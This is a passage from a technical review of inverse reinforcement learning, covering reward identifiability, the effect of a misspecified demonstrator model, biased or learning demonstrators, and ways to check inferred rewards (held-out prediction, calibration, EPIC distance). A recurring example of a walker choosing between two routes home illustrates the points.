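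|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward inferred in only one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, which counts against the usual argument that rewards carry over to new environments. In the evenly diverse sets, nearly all the improvement came from seeing several environments, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice mattered when some environments were redundant. In a set of 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. It often picked mazes where no goal could be reached. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable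 squares are equally good.

If the assumed randomness is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner that cannot change the environment can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the trajectories, called the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the set is smallest, and reporting that loss. If the person likes either the long route or the front gate, the loss is 0 today, because taking L is best in both cases. After the paths change, the best the agent can do is toss a coin, with an expected loss of 0.5. The designer can see from this number that the old trajectories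 are not informative enough for the new task.

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues extended feasible sets to data without an optimal demonstrator. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared bound $\epsilon^k$ on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. A reward stays in the set if, under that reward, every demonstrator is within their bound. Each bound adds a linear constraint, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The method needs no formula for how people choose.

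A careful person who takes the long route 73.1% of the time falls 0.269 short of the best possible result under the careful reward and 0.731 short under the hurried one. A declared bound of 0.3 on this shortfall therefore rules out the hurried reward. A bound of 0.8 rules out neither reward, and a bound of 0.2 wrongly rules out the careful one.

Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how poorly the truly optimal policy could still score under the remaining rewards. The first is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second needs no good demonstrator, but each badly wrong reward must violate at least one demonstrator's constraint, and the declared bounds must be nearly tight. In a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to 20 reduced the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward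 from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a language model, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above one with an error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five.

Even a small feasible set contains useless rewards, such as one that values every action equally. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be worse. They acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest tuning them. But $\epsilon^k$, like $\beta$, is an assumption about how rational the demonstrator is, and the trajectories alone do not determine it.

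### When the demonstrator model is unknown too

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what a learner can infer if it knows nothing about how rational the demonstrator is. The learner has every other advantage, including perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the demonstrator would do in every state. The demonstrator model is a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

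Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner maps the reward to $\pi$. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$.

The Boltzmann formula gives a less artificial example if $\beta$ can be negative, which means the person tends to choose what they like less. The probability of each choice depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

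| Reward | Demonstrator model | Probability of L | Best route by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.731 | L |
| Hurried | Boltzmann, β = −1 | 0.731 | S |

Watching the person in more environments does not help, since someone who always leans towards what they like less will do so everywhere. Suppose the learner gives $\beta = 1$ a prior probability of 0.9 and $\beta = -1$ a probability of 0.1, and starts with even odds on the two rewards. The probability of "careful" will approach 0.9 but never exceed it, however many evenings the learner watches the person mostly take the long route. Three long walks gave 0.953 in the earlier calculation only because that calculation assumed $\beta$ was positive.

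Armstrong and Mindermann also use a bound on regret by Everitt and colleagues (2017). It follows from a short calculation. Let $V_R^\pi$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of every return, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have under $R$, and at least one term on the left must be half of it or more. If every reward is possible, no policy can therefore guarantee less than half the worst possible regret. This worst-case result assumes nothing about what the person prefers, so it treats the possibility that they dislike everything they do like any other. An actual learner may do much better.

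### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help exclude a planner that ignores its reward. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

Suppose the person goes around the flowerbed on dry evenings and cuts across it in the rain. Three "degenerate" pairs fit this behaviour perfectly:

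| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Always returns the observed policy | Wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Always makes a mistake |

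An agent with the first reward has no reason to do anything. An agent with the second copies the person, and an agent with the third does anything except what the person would do.

The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum possible complexity. Running any compatible planner on its reward produces the observed policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, and each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy. A similar argument shows that even if the learner found the true pair $(p, R)$, adding two minus signs would give another compatible pair with the opposite reward.

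Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which answer to a decision problem is rational. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong pair.

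The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner acting on a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may well contain both, and the true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, simplicity would not distinguish the true pair from the others.

Another weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language that abbreviates the true pair to the single symbol "0", the true pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the best action, have short programs. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. Small differences in length matter even between pairs of "comparable complexity", because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit.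 Ten extra bits make a pair about 1,000 times less likely, so the choice of language could decide between a reward and its opposite. However, nobody could deliberately choose a language that favours the true reward without already knowing something about that reward.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a learner could still use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

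### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation cannot supply. They do not think the problem is hopeless, and *normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up post, argues that such assumptions can be simple. In the two-route example, one bit is enough. If people are more likely than not to choose the option they value more, $\beta$ is positive and the person is careful. Most of the methods in earlier sections make an assumption of this kind. How much harm a slightly wrong assumption does is a separate question.

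Known rewards can also break the tie, as in the supervised position, although the labels themselves depend on an assumption about what people wanted.

A further source is people's judgement of one another. People routinely decide that someone has made a mistake, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Their shared judgements exclude absurd answers more reliably than they settle difficult ones, which is consistent with the evidence of disagreement behind the conjecture. Almost everyone would reject the idea that the person hates every step of every walk, and this is enough to exclude the third degenerate pair. But they might well disagree about whether crossing the flowerbed in the rain was a lapse or a sensible choice.

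The last option is to look beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, yet both explain the call. Reading her decision procedure could show whether it uses the cards or Bob's confidence. Even this requires knowing what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is much harder to work out in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

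### What stays unpredictable even when the goal is known

Alice's case depends on her beliefs as well as her wishes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) isolate the role of beliefs. They ask whether an observer who has watched an AI system in one environment, and can measure its utility, can predict its decisions in a new one. They assume that the system chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the observed environment.

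Suppose we know that a person is careful and has always walked around a flowerbed. Then snow covers the flowers. The person will still go around if they believe walking on the snow damages the plants underneath, but may cut across if they believe the snow protects the plants. Their earlier walks are consistent with either belief.

In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Two models of the world fit all the earlier data equally well, but each makes a different treatment better for these patients. Outcomes range from 0 to 1, so before any behaviour is observed, the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observed behaviour narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI could still choose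 either treatment.

They prove exactly when observation can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Observation is more likely to rule one out if the new situation was already common in the old environment, and data from experiments in several environments narrow the range of possible decisions further. If the AI knows only that something about certain variables has changed, but not how, its earlier behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

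The results on transfer in active IRL assume that the demonstrator fully understands each new environment and acts accordingly. Someone who does not yet know where the rearranged paths lead will keep taking the long route, and a learner that makes this assumption will wrongly infer that they don't care about the front gate.

Hidden preferences widen the bounds on the second treatment's advantage again. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that when the recorded measure is good, the AI's measure is also good at least 90% of the time. The bounds then become −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows of no connection between the two measures, the bounds return to −1 and 1.

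## How much error a wrong model of the demonstrator causes

No model of a person is exactly right. If a slightly wrong model led only to a slightly wrong inferred reward, researchers who take the Bayesian position could accept the error and improve their models over time. If small mistakes in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong, the learner needs labelled examples or other evidence. Theorems support both conclusions, and they differ mostly in what they assume about the possible rewards.

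### Wrong models that still give the right reward

Let $f$ be the model that the learner assumes and $g$ the way the demonstrator really behaves, each a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner with unlimited data, which arrives at a reward $R_H$ for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. They use two standards for whether $R_H$ is good enough. Under the weaker one, $R_H$ must have the same optimal policies as $R^*$. Under the stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order.

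Suppose the assumed model $f$ meets the chosen standard when it is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ also meets the standard when the demonstrator follows a different model $g$ if and only if $g(R) = f(t(R))$, where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. For the stricter standard, $t$ may multiply the reward by a positive number, add potentials, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

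This explains why a wrong $\beta$ can be harmless. Choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. If a person has $\beta = 1$ and reward $R$, a learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ will infer $R/3$, which ranks all policies in the same order as $R$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that the Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard for any error in $\beta$, as long as the true $\beta$ is positive.

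Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The exact probabilities don't matter, so the model works whether someone takes the better route home 60% or 95% of the time. But it can fail for maximum-entropy demonstrators. They also value keeping their options open, so they may take a worse action more often than the best one.

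A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. If $t$ replaces a reward $R$ with one that has the same optimal policies, an optimal demonstrator's behaviour does not change, so $f(t(R))$ always equals $f(R)$. If the real demonstrator departs from optimality in a way the model can represent, the learner will therefore mistake the behaviour for optimal behaviour under some other reward.

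The result for $\beta$ requires that the learner can rescale the reward freely, which many learners cannot do. Suppose a learner is restricted to preference weights that add up to 1. A walker has weights 0.3 on saving time and 0.7 on sparing flowers, and $\beta = 3$, so she chooses the long route (L) over the short one (S) 77% of the time. With an assumed $\beta$ of 1, the learner would need a reward gap of 1.2 between the routes to explain this, but the largest gap it can represent is 1. It therefore infers weights of 0 and 1, as if she did not care about time. This error does no harm while L is best under both sets of weights. But if roadworks triple the time that S saves, S is worth 0.9 to her and L only 0.7, and an agent using the inferred weights would still always take L.

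### When a tiny error has a large effect

The inferred reward is more sensitive to errors in the discount factor than to errors in $\beta$. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a learner that assumes nearly the right discount factor will infer nearly the right reward. The two routes show why it may not.

Suppose being home is worth 20 to the walker, and her discount factor is 0.9. The short route gets her home in one step. The long route takes two, but gives her an immediate 0.8 for sparing the flowers. The short route is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ to her, and the long one $0.8 + 0.81 \times 20 = 17$, so at $\beta = 1$ she takes the short route 73.1% of the time. If a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, it calculates that the extra step reduces the value of being home by only 0.95, instead of the true 1.8. To explain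 the same behaviour, it must assign a value of −0.05 to sparing the flowers, and so infers that she slightly dislikes sparing them.

The error in the value of the flowers is 4.25% of the value of being home, so it can grow without limit as being home becomes more valuable. The general argument uses potentials, which can be arbitrarily large without changing the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator's discount factor is $\gamma_1$ and the learner evaluates the same reward with $\gamma_2$, the potentials no longer cancel, leaving $(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$. Many very different true rewards therefore produce the same behaviour, and the learner's estimate cannot be close to all of them.

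Errors about transitions have a similar effect. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain or lose 1,000, so its average reward is 0. If the learner assumes that the gain has a probability of 51%, it calculates an average of 20. In both cases, large amounts cancel out in the demonstrator's calculation but not in the learner's. A prior that makes very large rewards improbable would limit the error.

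### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem for each side. They measure model error as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real and assumed action probabilities, and reward error as the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$.

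Their negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. According to the true reward, the demonstrator should pick a number near 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The model is wrong only about this interval, so its divergence from the demonstrator is tiny. Yet the learner sees a single choice of 1 and infers that high numbers are best.

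Such a demonstrator has to be irrational at exactly the points that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the result unlikely to matter in practice, and prove a positive theorem about the average over datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, both evaluated at the true parameters. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, meaning the log-probability of every action, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$.

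With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing the learner's average log loss at $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$. The loss is lowest at $\tilde\theta$ and at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$ higher at $\theta^*$. The loss at $\theta^*$ equals the entropy of the demonstrator's choices plus the KL divergence. No model can have a loss below that entropy, so the difference between the two losses is at most the divergence. This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues require it for the demonstrator too.

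For the walk home, let $\theta$ be the amount by which L is better than S, anywhere from −2 to 2. With an assumed $\beta$ of 1, $c$ is about 0.105. Suppose the true $\theta$ is 1, but the person takes L 79.2% of the time instead of the predicted 73.1%. The divergence is then 0.01, and the learner infers a $\theta$ of 1.34. The squared error is 0.11, within the bound of 0.19. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself requires a divergence a quarter as large.

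Log-concavity requires that, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. This can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so someone who moves up may have either a low or a high value in mind.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, and the bound is proportional to the size of the mistake. But it is very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it allows a divergence of 80. The theorem is still compatible with the unlimited errors described above, because it assumes that rewards are bounded and that the data determine a unique $\theta^*$. A model error does the most harm in directions of the reward that the behaviour hardly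 constrains, so identifiability and misspecification are hard to study separately.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues each had only one unknown parameter. In three small grids, the unknown was the reward for reaching a goal past some lava, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. In both the grids and Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly as the demonstrators became more biased.

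In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues had ten volunteers play Lunar Lander. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from the pooled games, then had the learner model the demonstrator as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. The more of the human policy the mixture contained, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing pad's position. This is encouraging, but it is a favourable case because the mixtures moved straight towards the correct model. Real modelling work may fix one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting.

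### Irrational people can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational demonstrator can be better to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated people by changing one part of the planning calculation at a time. Some of these people were short-sighted or too optimistic, while others overestimated their control over events or disliked losses more than they liked equal gains. The learner computed an exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards in 20 random environments with ten states each.

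When the learner knew the exact bias and saw 30 steps of behaviour, it inferred the reward better from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour for at least one strength of every bias except the one about losses. Optimism helped most when each bias was at its best setting, but many other settings made inference worse.

A perfectly rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. They always take L over S, whether they value it more by 0.2 or by 2. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, a person takes L 55% of the time with a difference of 0.2 and 88% of the time with a difference of 2, so the learner can tell the two cases apart.

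Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information about the reward, out of 2 bits | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from the inferred reward |
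|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A different inference method produced the last two columns, where 1 is the best possible value. The return falls much less than the similarity does. If every reward leads to the same behaviour, inferring the wrong one does little harm until the environment changes.

When the learner wrongly used a Boltzmann model for people who had other biases, its posterior was often worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a large one. The learner infers that the large reward cannot be worth much more.

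In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. A learner could also confuse two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, and still do better than the Boltzmann learner. This suggests that researchers should identify which biases are present before trying to measure them. However, all of the demonstrators were simulated, and each had only one bias.

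### Demonstrators who are learning or teaching

Some demonstrators are still learning how the environment works. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the outcomes are swapped. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, each button is equally likely to give either fruit, so an observer can't infer which fruit someone prefers from their choices if that person understands the odds. Someone who is still learning tends to repeat a choice that gave their favourite fruit and avoid one that didn't, so an observer can infer their preference from how their choices change.

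Trajectories from a demonstrator who is still learning can even resolve the ambiguity from potentials. Giles and Chan built an environment with four rewards that differ only by shaping. The learner identified the true reward with near certainty within 500 trajectories from a demonstrator with $\beta = 5$ who was still learning. This worked because the demonstrator's value estimates all started at zero, so a potential changed how the first action they tried compared with actions they had not tried yet. The learner was given this starting point and the exact update rule, which would not be available for a real person.

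On a grid with 25 candidate rewards, the learner started by giving the true reward a probability of 4%. When it assumed that the demonstrator was experienced, though the demonstrator was still learning, this probability was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The learner did considerably better when it assumed that the demonstrator was learning in some way, even if the details were wrong. One parameter, between 0 and 1, determined how the demonstrator used later rewards to judge earlier actions. When its true value was 0.5, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

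The wrong model caused the most error in the earliest trajectories. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. But practice also removes the changes in behaviour that a learner with the right model of the demonstrator could use.

People may also choose their behaviour in order to teach. A careful walker who knows a robot is watching might take L every time to make sure it learns about the flowers. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, 2019) proves that when the person and the robot want the same outcome, it is safer for the robot to read behaviour literally than to assume the person is teaching.

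Suppose a walker takes the route that suits her preferences 95.3% of the time when she is teaching the robot and 73.1% of the time when she is ignoring it. If she is teaching but the robot assumes she is ignoring it, one L raises its probability of "careful" from 0.5 to 0.731 rather than 0.953, so it updates in the right direction but too little. If the robot wrongly assumes she is teaching, a single S lowers that probability to 0.047, even though a careful walker who isn't teaching takes S on about a quarter of her walks.

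### Inferring skill and preference together

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) treats $\beta$ as a measure of skill and infers it along with the preference weights. In the paper's simulations, people steered a robot through maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The learner saw 20 trips and assigned a probability to each listed combination of skill and weights.

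When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' learner assumed a clearly wrong skill level, such as expert for a novice, the error in the inferred values was about 100 times larger than with joint inference. The theorem that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless also holds for the maximum-entropy model they use, but only if the learner can rescale the reward to make up for the wrong skill level. Their learner couldn't, because its candidate weights had to add up to 1. It also had limited data. What they call regret is the difference between the values of states under the true and inferred rewards, not how much an agent would lose by acting on the inferred one.

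The true combination may not be on the list that joint inference uses. When it was missing, the same error was about six times larger than when it was on the list. A slower method that searches over all weights and skill levels reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied joint inference to six people who had drawn roads and restricted areas on a warehouse map and then steered a robot through it once. One person could have been skilled and indifferent to the roads, or unskilled and indifferent to the restricted areas, and both explanations fit the trip well. Another person took the longest path of the six and never entered a restricted area. The learner assigned most of the weight to a short path and none to avoiding restricted areas, and it attributed the long path to low skill. This may be correct, but nobody recorded what these people really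 preferred.

### A false belief that looks like a preference

A hurried walker takes the long route every evening because she mistakenly believes the short one is closed. A learner that assumes she knows both routes are open will become more certain each evening that she is careful.

Now suppose the learner allows a 10% chance, whatever her preferences, that she believes S to be closed. If she does, she takes L with certainty. After $n$ evenings on the long route, the probability that she is careful is

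$$P(\text{careful} \mid L^n) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.731^n + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.731^n + 0.9 \times 0.269^n + 0.2}.$$

| Evenings on the long route | "Careful", if she must know both routes | "Careful", if she may think S is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.582 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.504 |

In the last column the probability rises and then falls back towards one half. A careful person who knew about both routes would occasionally take S, so an unbroken run of L suggests that she isn't choosing between them. More evenings of the same behaviour will not show what she would do if she knew S was open. The wrong model gives the wrong answer with near certainty.

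Rawat and Rust describe the general problem by counting unknowns. In the park with 1,000 squares and four directions, a complete record of a person's behaviour gives 3,000 independent probabilities. Describing the person's beliefs about where each move leads can take four million numbers, and the rewards add more unknowns. The learner therefore needs information beyond the record of behaviour to separate beliefs from preferences.

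Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from recorded transitions and infer only the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that work directly from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption. The assumption is false for the walker. The record shows that S is open, so the analyst concludes that she avoids it by choice.

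The opposite approach is to start from a known reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By fixing the reward and restricting the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affects their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve suboptimally. An analyst who assumed the players' beliefs were correct might have inferred instead that they enjoy serving in certain directions.

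If neither the person's reward nor her beliefs are known, giving her new information can separate the two. For example, someone could put up a sign at the junction saying that the short route is open. If the walker reads it and then mostly takes S, she was mistaken before. If she keeps to the long route, she probably likes it. This experiment is easy to run, but it works only if the learner has thought of the false belief she actually holds. Rawat and Rust also note that there is relatively little work on telling irrational beliefs apart from an inability to find the best action.

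### Fitting β on tasks with known rewards

Known rewards also offer a way to measure $\beta$. Suppose a researcher pays someone so that L is worth exactly 1 more than S, and the person takes L on 80 of 100 evenings. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \log\frac{80}{20} \approx 1.39,$$

with a standard error of 0.25. The learner can then use this value when it watches the same person on tasks whose rewards are unknown. An accurate $\beta$ is useful even where a wrong one would leave the ranking of policies intact, because it determines how confident the posterior is and how much weight demonstrations get relative to other feedback.

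The estimate of $\beta$ is accurate only if the assumed reward is accurate. If the person has a private preference for S worth 0.5, the true gap between the routes is 0.5, and $\beta$ is really about 2.77. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. When they wrongly assumed they knew a person's preferences, they often overestimated or underestimated the person's skill. For unskilled demonstrators, doubling the number of trips to 40 did not help.

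A second difficulty is moving $\beta$ from one task to another. $\beta$ depends on the units of the reward, so a value measured with money applies to flowers only if the researcher knows how much money a flower is worth to that person. People also make more mistakes when a task is unfamiliar or they are tired. Researchers measure $\beta$ on tasks with known rewards, which are often short and artificial, but then use it on tasks with unknown rewards, which may be long and complicated.

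Finally, $\beta$ describes only how random someone's choices are, but many mistakes are systematic. If the researcher pays the walker to take the short route while she still believes it is closed, she will take the long one every evening. The best-fitting $\beta$ is then negative, as if she were trying to lose money. A learner that used this value to interpret her other choices would infer the opposite of her preferences.

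## How an inferred reward or label can be checked

An inferred reward or label has to be checked against something the inference did not use, such as a reward known in advance, a new agent, a new environment or the person's own answers. The learner's own posterior is not enough, because a learner that wrongly assumes the walker knows both routes home becomes more certain of its mistake with every evening it observes. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one kind of evaluation is often not enough either, because the link between a reward and the behaviour it produces is ambiguous.

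The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. We compare them using the earlier case, where a person chooses the long route (L) over the short one (S) to spare the flowers, and we suppose that the learner infers the front-gate reward instead.

### Recovering a planted reward

Researchers can pick a reward, simulate a demonstrator who has it, and test whether the learner infers it. Most of the experiments in earlier sections work this way. The test also works for labels, as when Li and colleagues compared 1,000 known tasks with the ones their relabelling inferred. This kind of test catches programming errors, samplers that miss part of the posterior, and data too limited to determine the reward. Researchers have little reason to trust a method on real people if it fails this test.

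Researchers learn much less from passing a test on simulated demonstrators than from failing one, because the simulated demonstrator usually follows the same formula that the learner assumes. They can give the demonstrator a different bias from the one the learner assumes, but this covers only the biases they have thought of. They also need to check the inferred weights separately from the sorting of trajectories. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler sorted all 20 trajectories correctly even though its inferred weights were nearly unrelated to the true ones.

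### Predicting held-out behaviour

A researcher can also hold out some trajectories, infer a reward from the rest, and measure how well it predicts the held-out ones. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it works for real demonstrators. It detects overfitting and some wrong demonstrator models. For the walker who thinks S is closed, the careful reward with $\beta = 1$ gives a run of 20 long walks a probability of $0.731^{20}$, or about 1 in 500. Such a low probability strongly suggests that an assumption is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Increasing $\beta$ to 5 raises the probability to 87%, and the learner still infers that she is careful.

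The test cannot distinguish between two rewards that predict the same actions. The front-gate reward and the true one do, so observing more evenings will not tell them apart. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the version that predicted actions best inferred nearly useless rewards.

Scoring a reward on any kind of test data has a related problem. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a good score guarantees accuracy only for situations like those in the data. An agent that optimises the reward will move into other situations, where the reward may be wrong.

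### Calibration

A learner is calibrated if the claims to which it assigns 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. Checking calibration catches overconfidence, which a count of correct answers can miss. Suppose half of all walkers are careful and the true $\beta$ is 1, but the learner assumes 2. After three long walks, it assigns "careful" a probability of 0.998, while only 95.3% of the people who walk this way are careful. The learner's best guess is the same under either value of $\beta$, so its accuracy would not reveal the error.

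Behaviour alone is enough to check whether predicted choices are calibrated, but this check misses the same errors as held-out prediction. Checking the calibration of the inferred reward itself requires a true reward to compare it with. QVIRL's 90% intervals passed that comparison, but in simulations where the learner was given the true $\beta$.

A calibrated learner can also be useless. If half of all walkers are careful, a learner that answers 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

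### Distance to a known reward

Even when the true reward is available, subtracting it from the inferred reward is a misleading way to compare the two. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values without changing the best behaviour. A reward with tiny values is also numerically close to its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to deal with this. For rewards that depend on a state, an action and the next state, the first step is to compute

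$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from a chosen distribution of states, and $A$ is a draw from a distribution of actions. This formula removes potentials from the reward. Suppose someone adds $\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average of $\Phi$ over the state distribution. The three terms in the expectation then change by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \gamma^2 m$, $\gamma m - \Phi(s)$ and $\gamma^2 m - \gamma m$. These changes and the added potentials sum to zero.

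The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores scale, so equivalent rewards have distance 0. A reward and its negative have distance 1.

The walk home is a single decision, so we can set $\gamma = 0$. The first step then only subtracts the average reward at the junction. That average, taken over both routes and both endpoints, is 0.5 for both the true reward and the front-gate reward.

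| Transition | True reward after step 1 | Front-gate reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L, ending at the front gate (today) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S, ending at the back door (today) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
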